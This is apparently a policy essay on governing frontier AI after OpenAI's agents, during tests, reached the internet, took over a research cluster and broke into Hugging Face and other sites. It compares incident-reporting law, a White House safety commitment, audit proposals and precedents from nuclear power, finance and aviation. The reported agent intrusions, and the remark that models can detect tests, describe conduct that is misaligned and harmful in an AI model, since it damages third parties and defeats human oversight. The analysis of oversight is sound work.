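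Government investigators can ask for more. Alabama's attorney general joined a letter from several states demanding answers, then announced a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General (2026)). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. He told a conference that the matter was "a top priority" (Cheng (2026), *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). Bonta also enforces SB 53, so his investigation could produce the first authoritative view of whether OpenAI broke its framework.

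The Federal Trade Commission is instead relying on consumer protection law. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, so if a company misleads customers about keeping a safety promise it published voluntarily, that promise can become evidence against it.

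These inquiries do not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident, so the gap in the law is less serious than it first appears. But they started weeks after the intrusion, in response to public accounts of it. Subpoenas are a poor way to discover incidents, though they work well for learning more about ones already known.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, and require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

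Its definition of a serious incident was narrow, covering only conduct capable of both bypassing "a third party's security controls" and compromising that party's confidential information. The break-in at Hugging Face clearly qualifies. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster does not, because it involved no third party. An attack that only knocked a website offline would not qualify either, because it would not compromise confidential information.

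OpenAI used a wider test to decide whom to notify. Duball reports that it had notified 100 outside organisations by September 30. The notices included cases in which its models had bypassed security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website. OpenAI had good reasons to notify widely, since notices cost little and may reduce its legal exposure. Still, its example shows that a company can apply a wider test, and California could adopt the one OpenAI used.

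On a favourable view, OpenAI's request is what legislators should want from developers. The company had learned from a bad experience that the greatest danger may come before a model's release, and it asked for a rule that reflected this. Arnold and Llerena, who do not sell models, had already recommended that transparency laws pay more attention to unreleased models. Governor Newsom's office says that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

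Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, sees another possible motive. He argues that the new duties could protect established companies with a regulatory "moat", because smaller developers would have to pay for more staff and monitoring (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made the same argument in 2025, when it warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura accepts that the protections may also be necessary.

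His objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, who already carry most of SB 53's burdens. The duties would still favour OpenAI over rivals of similar size, since it had begun paying for much of this monitoring before asking the state to require it. But any safety rule favours companies that already follow it. A law that binds everyone also removes the disadvantage of being careful alone, which Anthropic gave as its reason for abandoning its pause promise. The proposal's details matter more than OpenAI's motives, and the proposed definition of an incident would leave many of the early signs unreported.

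Wiener thinks California should have acted sooner. He told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the intrusion. OpenAI opposed that bill too, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits of the largest developers. An audit might have found that some tests were running without monitoring, but an annual one could easily have missed a problem that developed between May and July.

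### Relying on companies to speak

Regulators learned about the intrusion because Hugging Face detected it and chose to announce it, and OpenAI then chose to identify itself. Hugging Face had a capable security team, and many other victims would not have noticed the intrusion or known whom to suspect.

Other incidents became public more slowly. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* also describes a May incident involving the software-sharing service RubyGems and a June break-in at a health portal run by Australia's government. OpenAI made no report about RubyGems, and has not disclosed whether it informed the EU's AI Office of the break-in at the portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what EU law requires may be part of the reason.

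In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, KQED warned that other developers might have had them too. Within two months, Meta and Google had confirmed failures of their own. Nobody can say how many incidents remain private, or whether the companies that disclosed the most have the worst controls or are the most candid.

When disclosure is voluntary, companies also have a reason to keep quiet. Arnold and Llerena note that a developer that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny, and subpoenas have followed OpenAI's disclosures. They propose requiring developers to report events that would change the government's understanding of the risks, even if those events cause no harm. A developer could send a short notice first and the details later, and an agency would have the power to ask further questions. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to tell the state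 in May that its agents had reached the internet, six weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

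## The White House commitment of September 2026

Six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on September 29, 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The signatories were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. President Trump also signed it. All of the companies except xAI had signed the 2023 pledges. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

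Trump called the document "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The text leaves room for one later, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

### The four promises

Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length.

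| Layer | What the company promised | What would clearly break the promise | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats | Having no controls in one of those areas | Staff, and an auditor whose contract covers that area |
| Oversight team | To empower a team that makes sure the controls work and that problems get fixed | Having no team, or leaving a known problem unfixed | The team, and any directors it tells |
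| Outside assessment | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hiring nobody | The board, and the public only if the company names its auditor |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | Having no committee, or filling it with executives | Investors, where the company discloses its committees |

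The first promise covers monitoring "during training and deployment". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a company could say that a test is neither training nor deployment. The same sentence also requires controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which may well apply to tests. But companies promise only to have controls with this purpose. If a model breaks into another company, its developer can reply that it kept the promise because it had robust controls, even though they failed.

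The second promise comes closest to addressing the failure that OpenAI's employees described, in which executives heard that monitoring was inadequate and carried on testing. A company that left such a problem alone would break its promise to fix "any issues", but the text sets no deadline and does not explain what makes a team "empowered". *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) identifies four choices a company must make about such a team: which controls it examines, whether employees or outsiders do the work, how often they do it, and how much sensitive information they see. The commitment leaves all four to the company. Even so, it asks for a form of internal audit, which many developers' safety frameworks did not mention in 2025.

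The third promise is the most important for outsiders, and its main weakness is the word "independent". In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assessment firm objects that the text does not specify which assessors are qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks, and still receive a favourable report. Schellman sells this kind of assessment and would gain from rules requiring accredited assessors, but Desai's objection applies to any assessor. METR and Redwood Research had no stake in OpenAI's controls when they investigated the intrusion, and the company still limited them to 18 days of evidence.

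The third promise is a larger step for Meta than for most of the other companies, because Meta had refused to sign the EU code, which normally requires outside evaluation.

The fourth promise is the easiest to check, because listed companies normally disclose their board committees. But a committee is not necessarily independent. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so even directors with no other tie to the company hold their seats with his consent. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen had already proposed amending corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups. A chief executive could at least not quietly abolish a committee that the law required. Fan and Nguyen discuss OpenAI, where putting a nonprofit board over a commercial company led to a public struggle for control.

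None of the four promises requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The 2026 commitment is weaker on disclosure than the 2023 pledges, which included public reports on each major new model.

### Who would object to a breach

The text attaches no consequence to breaking any of the promises, so a "morally binding" commitment depends on someone disapproving when a company breaks it. The obvious person to do so is Trump, the only signatory who does not run an AI or chip company. He told reporters that he was "seeing tremendous self-policing", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and promised the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million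 in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. There is no evidence that the money affected the commitment, but it is a poor arrangement when the person best placed to criticise a company has financial supporters among those who run it.

Voters are less satisfied. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended nine days before the signing, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But voters can punish only a breach they hear about, and the commitment gives them little information for detecting one.

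### Deadlines, and no named auditor

Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted the day after the signing that the document named no auditors. It also set no dates. The dates came on December 3, when the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that Trump had announced in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

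Under the agreement described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of its independent board committee. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

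The White House statement did not name an auditor for any of the six companies, which had four weeks left to hire one. Some may already have a candidate. METR, for example, reviewed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report in November, though that is a much narrower task than assessing whether all of a company's controls work.

Companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards, so at first an auditor may have nothing to audit against except the company's existing practices. Each company also writes its own internal standards. If one company's standard requires monitoring of every test and another's requires monitoring of most tests, both could pass an honest audit with very different controls.

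The description of the auditor's job also changed between the two documents. In September the companies promised independent assessments of whether their controls were working. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The difference may only be loose drafting, but an auditor who monitors safety becomes one of the controls, so someone else would have to assess the auditor's work.

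Still, the dates are an improvement. "Hire an external auditor by December 31" is specific enough that a company could clearly break it, unlike "robust internal controls". After that date, a journalist can ask each company which auditor it hired.

### The June order and voluntary testing

The commitment exists alongside an older federal scheme in which the government reviews the models themselves. That scheme is a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before their developers release them, under an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. On August 4 the White House discussed the framework with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to make the details public.

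There are fair reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing the tests for whether a model helps with biological weapons would help people who want to make such weapons, and developers could train their models to pass the tests. Those reasons do not apply to the basic terms, such as how long the government has to review a model, whether it sees the version without safeguards, and what happens if it objects. Unless those terms are public, an outsider cannot tell whether a company that says it "took part in the federal review" gave officials two months with the model or one afternoon.

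The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the natural body to do the testing. It has tested models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, by agreement with their developers. The day after the June order, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal policy. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wanted a stronger CAISI to be the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring how far AI systems are improving themselves. CAISI's present budget is far too small for that.

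Government testers at CAISI can find out whether a model is able to break into a network, while auditors under the Joint Commitment are supposed to find out whether the developer would notice if it did. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI knew that its models could hack but was not monitoring the tests properly. A government evaluation of the finished model could easily have missed that failure.

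The administration has described the whole arrangement as cooperation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, the vice president expressed a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Yet the government issued its directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 only ten days after the June order. Companies therefore know that the government can do them great damage, which is one of the conditions Ayres and Braithwaite set for cooperation to work. But neither the directive nor the commitment ties that power to a broken promise, so a company has reason to stay on good terms with the White House but not necessarily to keep its controls in order.

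### What general law could do

The commitment is not a law, but a company that makes a public promise can still run into laws about what companies tell people.

**Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, even if the claims are not in a contract. In 2011 the commission accused Google of breaking its own privacy promises and of falsely claiming to follow a voluntary set of privacy principles for American companies. Google settled and accepted a binding order that required independent privacy assessments for 20 years. A year later it paid $22.5 million over allegations that it had violated the order.

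The same could happen here, but the commission would face two difficulties. It can usually get only an order for a first deception, so a fine would have to wait for a second offence. It would also have to show that the commitment mattered to customers. The companies wrote that each should develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", which would help the commission show this.

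The FTC might not bring such a case, because it would be accusing a company of breaking a pact with the president, who appoints the commissioners. Duball points out that Trump left the FTC off a list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. The FTC had nevertheless subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by October. State attorneys general can enforce their own consumer protection laws without federal permission.

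**Securities law** bars a company from knowingly or recklessly misleading investors about something important to them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia all have publicly traded shares, and the rule also covers private share sales. Courts tend to dismiss phrases like "robust internal controls" as vague optimism that no sensible investor relies on. A company that promises to hire an auditor and then doesn't has committed fraud only if it never meant to hire one.

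The new deadlines make this law more relevant. If a company announces in January that an independent auditor is at work, it has made a statement of fact that could be false. Investors would still have to show that they lost money because of the statement. A company can reduce its exposure by disclosing the risk in advance, as Anthropic did when it warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering.

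**Contract law** is the least promising route. A contract normally needs an exchange and an intention to be legally bound. The government promised the companies nothing in return for the four layers, and the phrase "morally binding" strongly suggests that nobody intended legal force. A customer can make the promises enforceable by writing them into its own contract. The federal government buys a lot of AI, and an agency could, without any new statute, require an outside assessment as a condition of purchase. A supplier that knowingly lied about having one could then owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

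Company law may give the fourth promise an effect that its drafters did not mention. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no effort to oversee a central risk or who consciously ignore warnings about it. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed such a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, partly because the board had no committee on food safety. Directors who receive an auditor's report on missing safeguards will find it hard to claim later that they did not know. These suits are difficult to win, but they name directors personally as defendants.

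All these routes punish a company only for saying something false or ignoring what it knew, so a company that never describes its controls in detail is fairly safe from most of them.

### Flexibility or liability

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the commitment. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the commitment balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety.

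This argument has some merit. Anthropic's quick biology tests stopped being informative within about two years, and a statute that required them would now waste time. The commitment names no test, so it will not go out of date in the same way. A company that invents a better form of monitoring can adopt it immediately.

But this is an argument for leaving out technical detail, and much of what the commitment omits is not technical. It omits who counts as independent, when an audit is due, and whether the public may read it. Accountants settled these questions for company finances long ago, and the answers would not change with the next generation of models.

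Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, rejects the whole approach. He told NPR that "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers were the only way to reduce the harm. His reason is that the public bears the costs of the developers' unsafe decisions. An invented example shows how liability is supposed to correct this. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and removes a 1 percent chance of doing $10 billion of damage to other people:

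0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

The safeguard costs $50 million and prevents $100 million in damage. A developer that would have to pay for all the damage will buy it, even if no official knows it exists. This makes liability attractive in a field where companies know more than regulators. But a developer that expects to pay for only a third of the damage will not buy the safeguard, because it would save only about $33 million.

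The share could well be low for AI. A catastrophe might cost more than the developer is worth, and victims may not know whom to sue unless the developer identifies itself, as OpenAI did to Hugging Face. So liability works much better with a duty to report incidents, and Pascal is right to ask for regulation as well.

The question has reached the courts before Congress has acted on it. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco, which alleges that the Hugging Face intrusion broke a California computer fraud law and that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If the plaintiffs win, developers will have a much stronger reason to monitor their tests than the commitment gives them.

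Audit reports written under the commitment would also be valuable evidence in a lawsuit, so companies may ask auditors to put less in writing, or hire them through lawyers to try to keep the reports confidential. Capital One tried to withhold an outside firm's report on its 2019 data breach this way, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over. A law could settle the matter by requiring the audits and specifying who may read the reports. After the signing, Zuckerberg called the commitment "a start", and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

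## Proposals for a supervised industry body, and three precedents

Under the Joint Commitment, each company hires its own auditor and writes the standards the auditor applies. A shared body could set one standard for every developer, and several of the largest now want such a body. They disagree about whether it should be private or public, and whether it should be able to stop a release.

### Google's plan for a private regulator

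Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Google suggests Commerce, Treasury or Energy as possible supervisors. The proposal is modeled on bodies such as FINRA, which write binding rules for their members subject to a government veto.

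Any company that has developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a frontier model would be one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as in SB 53, but Google wants to replace this threshold quickly with a test based on what a model can do. The board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, in proportions Google doesn't specify. Because industry would fund the body, it could pay market salaries to specialists whom a government agency can seldom afford.

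The scheme would work in stages:

1. Each developer publishes its own safety framework, with tiers of risk and safeguards for each tier.
2. Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the developer followed that framework. Google calls this a "procedural" audit.
3. Before releasing a "materially new" model, the developer attests to the FARO that it followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.
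4. Later, once the FARO has adopted technical standards, auditors could test the models themselves against them.

Until the last stage, a company with an undemanding framework could pass every audit. The attestation is also a form of self-certification. Google's paper sets no waiting period during which the FARO could examine the model, and no penalty for a false attestation. It isn't clear that audits would be compulsory. The paper lists them among the elements of meaningful policy, but Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls them voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

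Google also wants three protections for audited companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards. Companies could respond to findings and plan corrections before the report became final. The final report would go to the FARO in confidence. The second protection is normal in financial auditing, and some secrecy is reasonable where a report describes security flaws. The limit on documents is harder to defend, because model cards are already public and an auditor who read only such documents would probably not have discovered that OpenAI was running its cyber tests without proper monitoring.

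### Hassabis's version, and the companies' positions

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more demanding plan in July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It also takes FINRA as its template and expects industry to provide most of the money. But the body it proposes would test AI models. Developers would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Models below the frontier, including most of those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

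Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were among those who praised the idea. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint body to test models before release, according to a CNN report summarised in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). Hassabis had hoped to have his proposed body working "before year-end", Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

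Anthropic proposes a new public agency that could test frontier models and block the release of any that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). Google's plan has no such power in its early stages, and Hassabis's would gain it only after a trial period. The table below is based mainly on the comparison in that paper.

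| Company | Who would examine models | Power to stop a release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI, as the government's central testing body | Not addressed | Wants every state law to require them |
| Microsoft (2023 paper) | A new regulator that licenses models and the data centres that train them | Yes, by refusing a licence | Part of licensing |
| Meta | Government staff, who would see partly trained models | No, and it rejects review before release | Not mentioned |

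Microsoft's paper predates most of the events in this debate, and Nadella's praise for Hassabis suggests that a private body would now satisfy the company. Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". Meta's position on audits is odd given that Zuckerberg promised an outside assessment of the company's controls in the Joint Commitment.

### The FRONTIER Act

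A bill in Congress would have a public official license private verifiers. Six House members, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it. The details in the table come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

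| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, with an annual outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

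The minimum requirements would limit how little a company can promise, whereas California's SB 53 sets no such limit. The bill also counts each day of a continuing violation separately, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day. SB 53 leaves open whether each day counts separately.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also has a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report once it reasonably believed that an incident had occurred. OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, though only once it had traced the attack to its own agents. Whether the unauthorised internet access in May would have counted depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define.

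The licensed verifiers would have more power than the auditors in Google's plan. They could see unredacted records at any time and would report at least every six months to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer couldn't negotiate changes first. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This discourages leniency, but the developer still chooses its verifier. The standard is also loose. A model meets it if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with enormous expected benefits could pass while carrying a risk that most people would refuse.

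If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development or use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in court. The bill makes this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds. Axios reported in July that officials had already improvised restrictions twice that summer, for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A procedure with stated reasons and an expiry date would be fairer to the companies and easier for outsiders to judge.

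In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this and to the bill's lack of a route for whistleblowers. The whistleblower objection is more damaging, given the staff warnings at OpenAI.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. The bill was still waiting in two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and as of mid-September no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If HB9925 does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors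 will have to introduce it again. Members of the new Congress want stronger AI rules, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

Even if the bill passed quickly, it would take time to have an effect. The government would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire a verifier. If the president signed the bill in mid-2027, some developers might not have a verifier until 2029.

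### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside assessments had repeatedly proved limited in industries from finance to aviation. The usual example of an industry body that worked comes from nuclear power. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every US operator belongs to it.

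Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff on loan from other plants, who can recognize a well-run control room and know where to look for problems in a bad one. The team watches people work, interviews them, and grades the plant from 1 to 5. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO revealed the grades at private meetings of chief executives, where those with poor results faced their peers. A poor grade also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's assessments when it sets premiums.

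Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's leaders that their management was to blame, and top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended heavily on the NRC's power to close a plant.

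In 1980 American reactors produced about 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. That figure rose to 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. But every operator belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemical companies. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979, and *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram 2012) attributes a gain of about 10 percent in plants' operating performance to deregulation and the sale of plants to larger operators. INPO probably helped, but the evidence can't show how much.

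INPO and the NRC both inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but neither caught the corrosion that workers found there in 2002. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin metal liner to hold in the coolant.

INPO keeps its reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold copies that INPO had given it voluntarily. Supporters argue that confidentiality makes plant staff speak more openly. Google could make the same argument for its confidential audits. But the NRC also inspects plants itself and publishes its findings, so the public does not have to rely on INPO. A FARO would operate without a regulator that inspects AI companies and publishes its findings.

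### FINRA: private rules that need public approval

Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. FINRA files each proposed rule change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it for comment and, except for some minor changes, must approve it before it takes effect. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative and hear appeals from firms and brokers that FINRA has punished. This resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that an industry body, rather than each company, writes the rules.

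In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty, over service failures and misleading information. FINRA's record against misconduct by individual brokers is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records and found that about 7 percent of advisers had a history of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who lost them found another job in the industry within a year.

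The larger failures concerned powerful members and fraud. In the 1990s FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, did not act against dealers on the Nasdaq exchange who were coordinating their prices to keep trading costs high. Two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, exposed the pattern in 1994 by studying published price quotes. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD and found that the dealers had had too much influence over it. A committee of FINRA's board later found that, between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources had credibly warned the organisation about Allen Stanford's investment scheme. The fraud, which eventually involved about $7 billion, did not collapse until 2009.

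The Nasdaq case is encouraging in one way, because outsiders could use public data to spot a problem that the industry's own regulator had not acted on. The equivalent data for AI, such as complete test results and logs of what models do inside a company, is mostly private.

In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power unsupervised. A FARO that kept models off the market could face the same objection. Its supervising agency would then need enough expertise to review such decisions quickly.

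### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, faulty readings from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the agency's behalf.

The law lets the FAA delegate certification tasks to a unit inside a manufacturer. The unit's members review designs and tests and decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether they meet its rules. Boeing paid the members of its unit and controlled their careers. The unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had about 45. The FAA had sound reasons to delegate, since it could hardly examine every part of an airliner itself and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. AI developers make the same argument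 about frontier models.

MCAS originally acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. One of Boeing's senior pilots had already persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, on the understanding that it worked only at high speed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had learned of the change and concealed it from the FAA officials who decided what training airlines needed. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him. Boeing had a strong interest in avoiding extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

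The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft describes another omission. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about a 2012 simulator test but did not tell the agency. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. The FAA's guidance assumed a response within about four seconds.

Delegation explains only part of the failure, because FAA officials themselves made the decision about training, relying on what Boeing told them. A regulator that keeps the final decision can still get it wrong if the company controls the evidence.

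Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate more only weeks before the first crash. In December 2020 it changed course and passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law:

- requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, such as changes to systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command
- gives the FAA a say in who joins a manufacturer's certification unit
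- lets the unit's members speak directly to the FAA and forbids managers to interfere with them
- restricts delegation for critical new design features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react
- extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

These changes did not make the employees fully independent. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that retaliation was still possible in Boeing's reorganised unit, for instance through decisions about pay.

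### How closely AI resembles each industry

| | Nuclear plants | Brokers | Boeing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurable safety** | Good, through shutdowns, equipment failures and radiation doses | Partial, since trades leave records but fraud is hidden | Good for aircraft in service, poor for a new design | Poor, because tests are ambiguous and models can detect them |
| **Number of firms** | About two dozen operators | More than 3,000 | One large US maker of airliners | A handful of leading developers |
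| **Shared loss from one firm's accident** | High | Moderate | Low, since a rival may gain orders | Uncertain |
| **Regulator's own expertise** | High, with inspectors based at plants | High | Considerable, but too few staff | Low in the United States, growing in the EU |

The AI industry most resembles nuclear power in having few companies, so they could feasibly inspect one another. Musk proposed something similar in September, when he called for leading American and Chinese developers to test one another's models. But American utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so a visiting engineer could not use what he learned to take customers away. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things that are very valuable to OpenAI.

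AI developers are also less certain than nuclear plant owners to share the losses from one company's accident. Federal law can require every reactor's owner to help compensate the victims of an accident at any one plant, with a maximum contribution of more than $150 million per reactor. AI developers have no similar shared obligation. A disaster might lead governments to restrict all of them, or it might send one company's customers to its competitors. The Fable 5 directive restricted one company's model and left other companies' models on the market.

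The analogy is weakest on measurement. INPO's teams could grade a plant because the industry broadly agreed on what good operation looked like, and the grades could be partly checked against plants' later performance. Google wants the FARO to enforce "objective scientific measures", but few yet exist for the risks that matter most. The Institute for Security and Technology made the same criticism of OpenAI's plan for federal law, because its tests, comparable reports and audits rely on methods nobody has developed.

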